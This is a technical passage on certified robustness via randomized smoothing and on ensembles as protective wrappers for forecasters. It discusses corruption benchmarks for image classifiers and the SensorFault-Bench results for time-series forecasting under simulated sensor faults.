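Independent noise largely cancels out when averaged over a long history. With σ = 0.5, the noise in the average of 96 readings has a standard deviation of 0.05, compared with 0.71 for the difference between the last two readings. Smoothing therefore blurs a predictor's response to quick changes far more than its response to the overall level.

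Suppose two base predictors each have a forecast that jumps by 10, one when the average of the 96 readings crosses zero and the other when the latest hourly change does. If each quantity falls from 0.375 to −0.375, smoothing cuts the jump from 10 to 4 for the predictor that depends on the hourly change but leaves it at 10 for the one that depends on the average. A constant offset shifts the average by its full amount and does not affect the hourly changes, so smoothing dampens the response that this fault does not trigger.

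Independent Gaussian noise has the same strength in every direction of the input space and equal power at all frequencies, so it is no weaker against slow changes than against fast changes of the same norm. Slow faults fall outside the guarantee because they repeat a modest error in the same direction many times, which adds up to a large norm.

The effect is stronger for photographs because they contain more values. A small CIFAR-10 image has 3,072. With σ = 0.25 and 100,000 queries, the largest possible radius is 0.95, which covers a uniform brightening of about 4 levels out of 255. For a standard ImageNet picture with σ = 0.5, the largest radius is 1.91, which covers a uniform brightening of about one level.

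### Certified classifiers in fog and frost

These limits concern the distance from a clean input to a corrupted one. During a fault, the operator can also compute a new certificate at the corrupted input, which covers further small changes around it. *Certified Adversarial Defenses Meet Out-of-Distribution Corruptions* (Sun, Mehra and colleagues, 2021) has the main evidence on how large such certificates are. A revised version appeared in 2022 as *A Spectral View of Randomized Smoothing under Common Corruptions*.

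They smoothed classifiers trained on noisy images and tested them on corrupted versions of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Each collection has 15 corruptions at five levels of severity. Sun and colleagues sorted the corruptions by how quickly the changes vary across the picture:

- high frequency: three kinds of noise, pixelation and JPEG compression;
- middle frequency: four kinds of blur, and elastic distortion;
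- low frequency: brightness, fog, frost, snow and contrast.

The table gives the average certified radius, with a wrong label counted as a radius of zero. FourierMix is the training method proposed as a remedy, used here with its consistency penalty.

| Test images | CIFAR-10, noise training | CIFAR-10, FourierMix | ImageNet, noise training | ImageNet, FourierMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.461 | 0.535 | 0.600 | 0.750 |
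| High frequency | 0.435 | 0.521 | 0.385 | 0.567 |
| Middle frequency | 0.353 | 0.473 | 0.228 | 0.387 |
| Low frequency | 0.301 | 0.384 | 0.155 | 0.239 |
| Brightness only | 0.439 | 0.517 | 0.419 | 0.544 |
| Fog only | 0.187 | 0.275 | 0.013 | 0.039 |
| Contrast only | 0.137 | 0.220 | 0.027 | 0.069 |

With ordinary noise training, low-frequency corruption cut the average certified radius by 35% on CIFAR-10 and 74% on ImageNet, and fog cut it by 98% on ImageNet. Training methods that enlarge the certificates on clean images did not solve the problem. MACER, one such method, raised the average radius on clean CIFAR-10 images to 0.539, but its radius in fog was still only 0.232.

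An average radius can hide large differences between images, and *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (2024) rejects it as a metric. A classifier that certifies half the images at 0.9 and fails on the rest has the same average as one that certifies every image at 0.45. But the pattern also appears in the share of CIFAR-10 images that the noise-trained classifier labelled correctly with a radius of at least 0.25. That share fell from 65.4% on clean images to 61.9% under high-frequency corruption and 44.6% under low-frequency corruption.

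All these classifiers had trained on noise, so an operator with an unmodified predictor would start from a worse position.

### How much of the damage frequency explains

To test whether weather differs from pixelation only because it changes a picture more, Sun and colleagues added single wave patterns with a norm of 4 to CIFAR-10 images and certified 200 images for each pattern. The average certified radius was below 0.3 for low- and medium-frequency waves under all three training methods, and much higher for high-frequency ones. Since every pattern had the same norm, size cannot account for this difference.

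They attribute this to the training. Most of the variation in natural images is at low frequencies, while Gaussian noise is equally strong at all frequencies, so relative to the images, the noise mostly disturbs fine detail. A network trained on this noise learns to handle disturbed detail but is exposed to little disturbance in shading.

Two of their results suggest this is only part of the cause. Brightness is among the lowest-frequency corruptions, yet it lowered the CIFAR-10 radius by just 5%. Most of the loss in the low-frequency group came from fog and contrast, which both flatten the image. Flattening weakens the signal relative to the smoothing noise, which would shrink the certified radius whatever the corruption's frequency.

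The other result concerns CROWN-IBP, which certifies a network by tracking ranges of values through its layers, without smoothing noise. Under low-frequency corruption, its share of certified CIFAR-10 images fell from 39.1% to 24.9%, a relative loss of 36%, compared with 34% for smoothing with the same network design. Sun and colleagues take this as a sign that their finding extends beyond smoothing. It also means Gaussian noise cannot be the only source of the weakness.

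For the turbine operator, the training explanation hardly matters, since the forecaster never trained on noise. The arithmetic of long-lasting offsets applies in full.

### What FourierMix changes

FourierMix alters a training image by splitting it into frequencies, multiplying the strength of each frequency by a random factor and shifting its phase by a random amount. It then converts the result back into an image and blends it with rotated or otherwise displaced copies of the original. Training also penalizes the network for giving different answers to altered and noisy versions of the same image.

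Averaged over all 15 corruptions, the radius was larger than with ordinary noise training by 27% on CIFAR-10, 54% on CIFAR-100 and 55% on ImageNet. Much of this gain comes from the consistency penalty rather than the new images. On ImageNet's low-frequency corruptions, noise training alone gave a radius of 0.155, adding a simpler consistency penalty raised it to 0.220, and adding FourierMix images to that raised it to 0.242. The radius for fog stayed close to zero throughout.

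FourierMix requires retraining, with 90 passes through the data on ImageNet and 200 on CIFAR, so an operator with a fixed predictor cannot use it. *A Spectral View of Randomized Smoothing under Common Corruptions* also tests two lighter methods that adjust a few of the network's internal settings to the incoming data. Both slightly lowered the average CIFAR-10 radius, from 0.363 to 0.356 and 0.357.

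A later paper, *Certified Causal Defense with Generalizable Robustness* (2024), finds the same weakness under a broader change, where the test data come from a different source. In its example of coloured handwritten digits, a network that has learned to rely on colour will mislabel some digits when the colours change, which makes their radius zero, and be less confident about others, which shortens their radius. The proposed defence again trains the model, this time to rely on features that cause the label.

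### Matching the noise to a known fault

The offset needed so much noise because the guarantee had to cover every change of the same norm. If the operator cares only about constant offsets, the wrapper can draw one random number per query, with standard deviation τ, and add it to all 96 wind readings. With 1,000 queries, the certificate then covers offsets up to 2.46τ, so an offset of 0.75 needs τ = 0.30 instead of σ = 2.98.

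*TSS* (2020) applies this idea to images by adding noise to the parameters of a transformation, such as the amount of brightening or the angle of rotation. On ImageNet, it certified 70.0% of images against any brightness change of up to 40%. A change that adds 40% of the full range to every pixel has a norm of about 155, roughly 80 times the largest radius that ordinary smoothing could certify in the ImageNet tests above. Randomly searching for a harmful brightness change reduced an ordinary model's accuracy to 19.6%.

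Rotation was harder, with 30.4% of images certified for angles up to 30 degrees. Two brightness changes in a row make another brightness change, so adding noise to the amount of change covers all such changes. But rotating a digital image requires interpolating between pixels, and the certificate has to allow for the resulting errors. The *TSS* models were trained for the task, so these figures are better than an operator could expect from a fixed predictor.

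The guarantee can cover a fault without reducing its effect. Suppose the forecast rises by 100 kW for each standard deviation of wind. An offset of −0.75 standard deviations lowers it by 75 kW, with or without offset noise, because smoothing leaves a linear predictor unchanged. With τ = 0.75, the certificate gives a range of ±75 kW. Knowing how far the fault can shift the forecast is useful to the operator, but smoothing has not made the forecast more accurate.

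The method also requires the operator to know the family of faults beforehand. The certificate can combine several kinds of noise, provided they are jointly normal with a fixed covariance matrix Σ. The operator then replaces R/σ in the percentile formula with

√(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ),

which measures the fault in units of the noise along its own direction. Take offset noise with τ = 0.31 plus a little independent noise with σ = 0.1. With 1,000 queries, this covers an offset of 0.76 that lasts the whole 96 hours. If the offset starts halfway through the history, the certificate covers it only up to 0.05, hardly more than the 0.04 that the independent noise would cover alone. Without the independent noise, it would not cover such an offset at all.

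An operator could add noise to cover offsets that start at any hour, gain errors and timing errors, but each addition makes the noisy histories less realistic and the base predictor's outputs less reliable. Sun and colleagues chose to study unknown corruptions because developers rarely know at training time what will go wrong later. Matched noise is better suited to a sensor with a documented failure mode than to general protection.

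### From a certificate to safe use

*Position*, a 2025 paper on certified robustness and security, argues that certificates may create a false sense of safety, mainly because an attacked input can have a certificate just as a clean one can. It concludes that a missing certificate is the only dependable signal for a user.

The problem is at least as bad for forecasts, where certificates would fail as a fault alarm in the simplest case, a linear forecaster. Its certificate has the same width before, during and after a fault. The certificate is also rarely missing, because the largest available radius depends on the number of queries and not on the state of the sensor.

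The same point is a weaker argument against using certificates to bound errors. If the corruption has a norm of at most R, the range contains the clean forecast whether or not anyone can tell that the input is corrupt. *Position* accepts the equivalent statement for classifiers. But the user lacks a reason to believe the corruption is that small, and cannot get one from any calculation on the predictor.

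*Position* also warns that an attacker can escape a certificate by using a different norm, but under its own theorem the guarantee only shrinks by a known factor. An ℓ2 certificate of radius r still rules out harmful changes in which no single value moves by more than r/√d, where d is the number of values. For one channel of 96 readings with r = 1.23, that allows an error of 0.126 on every reading. This conversion is the offset calculation in reverse.

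Certificates may also help attackers by revealing where harmful inputs cannot be, so *Position* recommends showing certificates only to trusted users. Hiding them offers little protection against an attacker who has a copy of the model or can query it freely, because anyone who can run the base predictor on noisy inputs can compute the certificate.

*Position* predicts that certificates will make organizations neglect other safeguards. It supports this by analogy with privacy guarantees that turned into advertising, not with observations of people who deploy certified models. It answers the objection that partial protection is better than none by arguing that the word "guarantee" leads users to expect more than they get. That answer is persuasive for sensor faults, because the supplier of a smoothed forecaster could truthfully advertise a certificate at every hour while most of the faults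 in the benchmark lay outside it.

A guarantee can fail even when the fault is within the certified radius, because the proofs assume exact arithmetic and computers round. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* constructs a case in which the usual program certifies a radius of 1.26 although a change of size 0.8 alters the label, and it uses the same weakness to produce false certificates on CIFAR-10. The paper also gives a corrected procedure that runs at essentially the same speed, so an operator has little reason not to use it.

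A better use for a certificate is to translate a sensor's stated tolerance into forecast error. If the manufacturer guarantees readings within 0.1 metres per second and the channel's standard deviation is 4, each scaled reading can be wrong by at most 0.025. The error over the whole history then has a norm of at most 0.245, whatever pattern the errors follow. With σ = 0.25, the certificate runs roughly from the 16th to the 84th percentile of the noisy outputs. The operator can report that range as the limit on how far sensor error could move the smoothed forecast, as long as the sensor stays within its specification.

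## Tests under simulated sensor faults

Certificates at practical noise levels do not cover most of the larger sensor faults, so the operator needs tests to know whether a wrapper reduces the harm these faults do. Windmann and colleagues tested both smoothing and ensembles in their benchmark, SensorFault-Bench.

### The benchmark

The benchmark uses two to three years of hourly readings from each of four sources. Every model takes the last 96 hours of all channels as input.

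| Dataset | Forecast target | Input channels | Hours ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing | Fine-particle pollution at one station | 12 | 6 |
| Penmanshiel | Power of one wind turbine | 65 | 6 |
| ETTh1 | All channels of an electricity transformer | 7 | 96 |
| Traffic | Lane occupancy at every freeway sensor | 862 | 96 |

The Penmanshiel data match the turbine operator's task. The benchmark simulates eight faults, one at a time.

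| Fault | Strongest setting |
|---|---|
| Drift | Adds 0.75 standard deviations to every reading |
| Attenuation | Shrinks every reading to a quarter |
| Noise | Adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1 |
| Spike | Adds 7.5 standard deviations to one reading |
| Time stretch | Replays half the history at a fifth of its speed |
| Time compression | Replays half the history at ten times its speed, repeating the last reading if the data run out |
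| Stuck sensor | Freezes a channel at its first reading |
| Missing data | Repeats the last valid reading on all channels for half the history |

For each fault, the benchmark corrupts the same 10,000 test histories at random severities. Missing data affects every channel, and each of the other faults affects up to about half of the channels. The benchmark averages the squared error for each fault and scores the model on the fault with the highest average. The fault-time errors and degradation ratios below are for this worst fault. A wrapper can change which fault is worst, so the scores with and without it may refer to different faults.

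The researchers trained five kinds of forecaster on each dataset: DLinear (a linear model), GRU (a recurrent network), ModernTCN (a convolutional network), TSMixer (a network of fully connected layers) and PatchTST (a transformer that reads the history in short segments). They compared each forecaster with versions of it that used a protective method.

They tried up to 40 settings for each combination of dataset, forecaster and method, and kept the one with the lowest error on clean validation data. They chose the wrappers' settings the same way, which suits an operator who does not know what fault will occur. They repeated the training and selection with three random seeds. The results below are for the main seed unless another is named.

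The paper refers readers to a code repository for its settings. It does not list the number of models in each ensemble or the smoothing wrapper's noise level, number of queries or trimming share.

### Smoothing had almost no effect

The table gives averages over the five forecasters. Errors are in squared standard deviations of the target.

| | Beijing | Penmanshiel | ETTh1 | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
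| Clean error, no wrapper | 0.322 | 0.346 | 0.494 | 0.614 |
| Fault-time error, no wrapper | 0.444 | 0.412 | 0.588 | 0.808 |
| Smoothing: change in clean error | +0.002 | +0.003 | −0.001 | +0.011 |
| Smoothing: change in fault-time error | +0.003 | +0.003 | −0.001 | +0.008 |
| Smoothing: change in ratio | +0.001 | −0.002 | 0.000 | −0.021 |
| Ensembles: change in clean error | −0.009 | −0.007 | −0.005 | −0.017 |
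| Ensembles: change in fault-time error | −0.009 | −0.016 | −0.007 | −0.037 |
| Ensembles: change in ratio | +0.007 | −0.023 | −0.005 | −0.019 |

Smoothing changed the average fault-time error by 1% or less on every dataset, and raised it slightly on three of the four. Across 60 comparisons (five forecasters, four datasets and three seeds), smoothing raised the fault-time error in 33, lowered it in 12 and left it unchanged to three decimal places in 15.

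The degradation ratio makes smoothing look better than it is. With smoothing, the ratio fell in 25 of the 60 comparisons and rose in 15. But in 17 of the 25 where it fell, forecasts under the worst fault became less accurate.

PatchTST on the traffic data is the clearest example. The table shows its results without and with smoothing.

| Seed | Clean error | Fault-time error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
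| Main | 0.453 → 0.512 | 0.759 → 0.805 | 1.676 → 1.572 |
| 1001 | 0.453 → 0.491 | 0.813 → 0.829 | 1.794 → 1.687 |
| 1002 | 0.444 → 0.476 | 0.793 → 0.813 | 1.786 → 1.706 |

At the main seed, the worst fault added 0.306 to the error before smoothing and 0.293 after it. Smoothing reduced the damage from the fault by 0.013 but added 0.059 to the error on clean data, so the forecasts were worse both with and without the fault, even though the ratio improved. PatchTST also accounts for nearly all of the average fall in the ratio on traffic. Without it, the average change is −0.001 instead of −0.021.

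The largest real gain also came from PatchTST, on the Beijing data at seed 1001. The unprotected model was unusually sensitive to spikes, with a ratio of 3.460. Smoothing cut its fault-time error from 1.154 to 1.102, still more than twice that of any other forecaster trained at that seed.

Averaged over all eight faults, smoothing raised the error by 0.002 on Beijing, 0.003 on Penmanshiel and 0.010 on traffic, and left it unchanged on ETTh1. This average is a useful check because scoring only the worst fault could hide a benefit against the other seven.

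### Ensembles reduced errors, with one exception

Ensembles lowered the average error on clean inputs on all four datasets at every seed. At the main seed, they also lowered the average error during faults on all four datasets, by 1% to 5%. They lowered the error during faults in 52 of the 60 comparisons and raised it in seven.

The evidence that they lowered the degradation ratio is much weaker. Windmann and colleagues calculated 95% intervals by resampling the five forecasters. The intervals for the change in ratio included zero on every dataset, while the intervals for fault-time error excluded zero on every dataset except Beijing. The intervals are rough because there were only five forecasters, and they do not account for variation between seeds.

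Subtracting the error on clean data from the error during a fault gives the error that the fault adds. Ensembles removed none of this added error on Beijing, about 2% on ETTh1, 10% on traffic and 13% on Penmanshiel. These small reductions fit the earlier argument that averaging cannot remove an error that all the members share. The nonzero reductions on three datasets are expected if the members respond somewhat differently to the same fault. Much of the benefit of ensembles during a fault is also present on clean data.

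Results for PatchTST on the Beijing data varied widely between seeds. The table compares the single model with the ensemble.

| Seed | Clean error | Fault-time error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main | 0.338 → 0.331 | 0.465 → 0.453 | 1.376 → 1.368 |
| 1001 | 0.333 → 0.330 | 1.154 → 0.459 | 3.460 → 1.385 |
| 1002 | 0.330 → 0.320 | 0.445 → 0.611 | 1.347 → 1.910 |

At seed 1001, the ensemble cut the fault-time error by 60%. At seed 1002, it raised the error by 37%, even though its clean error was the lowest in the table. Because of this one result, ensembles raised the average fault-time error over the five forecasters on Beijing by 0.014 at that seed. Without PatchTST, they lowered it by 0.024.

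Results from seed 1001 suggest a cause. The 14 versions of PatchTST examined for this seed all had clean validation losses within 3% of the best. Four of them combined a wide network with a high learning rate. Spikes were the worst fault for these four, and their average ratio was 2.39. Noise was the worst fault for the other ten, and their average ratio was 1.33. On clean test data the two groups were almost equally accurate, with average errors of 0.340 and 0.336.

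Clean validation error therefore could not distinguish the fragile models from the robust ones. At seed 1001, the single model selected by this measure happened to be fragile, and the ensemble largely compensated for its weakness. At seed 1002, the single model was robust, and the ensemble may have included fragile members, although the published results do not identify them. If so, taking the median of the members' predictions would have reduced the effect of the spikes more than taking the mean, as long as the fragile members were in the minority.

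Before choosing an ensemble, an operator can look for this problem by adding artificial spikes to old data and checking each candidate separately. The check needs only black-box access and some past outcomes.

### Comparison with methods that retrain the model

Windmann and colleagues also tested five methods that alter the forecaster or its training. Besides adversarial and randomized training, these were:

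- fault augmentation, which trains on seven kinds of simulated fault that differ from the eight in the test;
- adaptive robust loss, which changes how heavily training penalizes large errors;
- RevIN, which rescales each history by its own mean and standard deviation and reverses the scaling in the forecast.

The table shows the average change in fault-time error, with the change in ratio in brackets. The RevIN averages exclude PatchTST, which already rescales its inputs this way.

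| Method | Beijing | Penmanshiel | ETTh1 | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | −0.038 (−0.136) | −0.026 (−0.059) | −0.005 (0.000) | −0.016 (+0.023) |
| Randomized training | −0.018 (−0.146) | −0.016 (−0.036) | +0.008 (−0.004) | −0.003 (+0.011) |
| Fault augmentation | −0.007 (−0.039) | −0.008 (−0.019) | +0.002 (−0.001) | −0.026 (−0.025) |
| Adaptive robust loss | −0.005 (−0.024) | +0.102 (+0.144) | +0.037 (+0.001) | +0.100 (−0.007) |
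| RevIN | +0.025 (+0.053) | +0.037 (+0.110) | +0.010 (+0.124) | +0.071 (+0.267) |

Adversarial training worked best on the two datasets with a single target, where it removed about a third of the error added by the worst fault and lowered the average ratio on both datasets at all three seeds. The worst faults on those datasets changed the recorded values, as the attacks used in training do. On ETTh1 and traffic, the worst faults were missing data and stuck sensors, and adversarial training removed almost none of the added error.

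Ensembles compare better with adversarial training on fault-time error than on the ratio. On the traffic data, they lowered fault-time error more than adversarial training did at every seed. The two methods were nearly level when the error was averaged over all eight faults instead of taken from the worst one. Ensembles lowered the average error by 0.008, 0.010, 0.007 and 0.022 on the four datasets, in the order of the table, and adversarial training lowered it by 0.006, 0.012, 0.007 and 0.024. An operator who can buy several models but cannot retrain them therefore loses little on average by using an ensemble, but is less well protected against the worst fault on the turbine and Beijing data.

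Judging a method by its clean error can be misleading. RevIN reduced average clean error more than any other method, by 0.045 on ETTh1 and 0.063 on traffic, but it raised average error during faults on every dataset at every seed. A lasting fault changes the mean and standard deviation that RevIN calculates from the history, which could distort the whole input and then the scale of the forecast.

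The choice of forecaster can matter as much as the choice of protection. On the turbine data, ModernTCN had the lowest clean error, 0.336 against 0.346 for GRU. Under its worst fault, GRU had an error of 0.368 and ModernTCN had 0.397. That 0.029 difference is larger than the average improvement from any of the seven methods on that dataset, and GRU had the lowest fault-time error at all three seeds. An operator comparing suppliers would have gained more from testing their models on corrupted histories than from adding a smoothing wrapper to the model with the best clean error.

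### Why smoothing did so little

Averaging over random noise leaves a linear predictor such as DLinear unchanged, so smoothing could not have protected it. On the Beijing data, smoothing raised DLinear's clean error by 0.004 or 0.005 at each seed and its fault-time error by 0.004 to 0.006. The two increases are about equal, as expected from averaging over a finite number of random queries.

The noise fault shows how smoothing differs from training on noise. If a linear forecaster has weights w and its readings carry random noise of standard deviation θ, then

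expected fault-time error = clean error + θ²‖w‖².

The history already contains the sensor's noise when the wrapper receives it. Adding more noise and averaging the outputs removes only the wrapper's own noise and leaves the θ²‖w‖² term in place. Randomized training minimizes a sum of the same form and so favors smaller weights. On Beijing, smoothing raised DLinear's fault-time error from 0.536 to 0.542, while randomized training cut it to 0.433 and added only 0.003 to the clean error.

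Linearity cannot be the whole explanation, because smoothing also did little for the four nonlinear forecasters. A nonlinear network can be nearly linear over the range of the added noise, in which case averaging changes its forecast little. Sensor faults, unlike deliberate attacks, are not chosen to produce inputs where the forecast changes sharply, so smoothing has less erratic behavior to remove.

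A very small noise level would also explain the results. The rule for choosing settings could favor one, since more noise usually raises the clean error. The missing settings prevent a direct check, but DLinear's errors allow a rough estimate. Averaged over its severities and numbers of affected channels, the noise fault on Beijing adds 0.127‖w‖² to the error, and the measured increase was 0.207. Smoothing with N queries adds σ²‖w‖²/N, and the measured increase was about 0.004. Dividing one by the other removes ‖w‖² and gives

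σ/√N ≈ 0.05.

The turbine data give nearly the same value. The noise level would then be about 0.16 with ten queries and 0.5 with 100. This estimate assumes that the wrapper adds fresh, equal noise to every channel, and it covers only DLinear on two datasets. It suggests that the noise was not negligible there unless the wrapper used very few queries.

Windmann and colleagues also checked whether choosing settings on clean data had held the methods back. They corrupted the validation data with the benchmark's own faults and chose the settings with the lowest error under the worst fault. This gave every method an advantage that an operator would not have, because the same faults were used for selection and testing. They ran one search for each method on each dataset, and the new rule changed the chosen settings in 18 of the 28 searches.

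For smoothing, this rule barely changed the clean error, by at most 0.001 on average on any dataset. The largest changes in the ratio all came from other methods. If the wrapper's list of settings had included a stronger noise level that reduced fault-time error, the rule should have selected it, and the clean error would probably have changed too. Selecting settings on clean data is therefore unlikely to be the main reason for the poor results, though a noise level outside the list might have worked better.

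Ensembles did improve somewhat with the new rule. On the Beijing data, their average reduction in fault-time error grew from 0.009 to 0.016, and the change in ratio went from +0.007 to −0.011. Using artificially corrupted data to choose ensemble members therefore seems worthwhile when the operator has several candidates.

### Results for time-series classifiers

Some related evidence comes from time series classification. *Boosting Certificate Robustness for Time Series Classification with Efficient Self-Ensemble* (2024) reports that randomized smoothing performs only modestly on this task and that useful guarantees are hard to obtain on datasets where the classifiers are fragile. The paper proposes a self-ensemble that raises the lower bound on the probability of the predicted label, which increases the certified radius.

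*Guaranteeing Robustness Against Real-World Perturbations in Time Series Classification* (2024) instead extends smoothing from added noise to arbitrary transformations of the input, combines it with conformal prediction, and demonstrates the method on a classifier for an automotive application. The extension is close to matching the noise to a known fault. Neither paper tests whether smoothing makes numerical forecasts more accurate during a fault, so neither contradicts the results from SensorFault-Bench.

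### What the benchmark leaves untested

The benchmark simulates every fault and applies only one at a time. A real failure may combine several, such as a drifting sensor on a network that also drops messages. The severities are common settings for comparing models, not estimates of how often faults of each size occur. The mix of severities affects a method's measured benefit. When the researchers drew mild faults more often, the average reduction in ratio from adversarial training on Beijing shrank from 0.136 to 0.057. They did not repeat this check for the two wrappers.

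The researchers also tried at most 40 settings for each combination, so they may have missed a better wrapper. They did not put a denoiser or filter between the added noise and the forecaster, although doing so had greatly improved smoothing in earlier work on images and pedestrian paths.

In their benchmark, Windmann and colleagues also did not test a wrapper around Chronos-2, the fixed predictor most like a purchased one. Chronos-2 is a large forecasting model that its developers trained on other data, so a user can apply it without further training. Without a wrapper, its clean error on the turbine data was 0.401, worse than the 0.389 from repeating the latest reading. On traffic, its worst-fault ratio was 1.911, the highest of any model at the main seed. Whether smoothing would help such a model is unknown.

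Faults can also increase error by a far larger factor than they did in the wrapper tests. In a separate experiment on the transformer data, the researchers forecast only the oil temperature, six hours ahead. This task is easy on clean data, where DLinear had an error of just 0.018. Its worst fault raised the error to 0.112, which is 6.2 times the clean error. For the six other models, this ratio ranged from 5.6 to 7.5. The researchers did not try either wrapper in this setting.

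Finally, the true outcomes never change in these tests, so the benchmark cannot detect a wrapper that also suppresses the forecaster's correct response to a real change in the process. To check for this, the turbine operator would need to replay periods when the wind or the turbine really changed, and compare the wrapped and unwrapped forecasts with the power output that followed. Windmann and colleagues also recommend validating any benchmark result against the faults of the system where the forecaster will run, so the operator should replay recorded sensor failures too.
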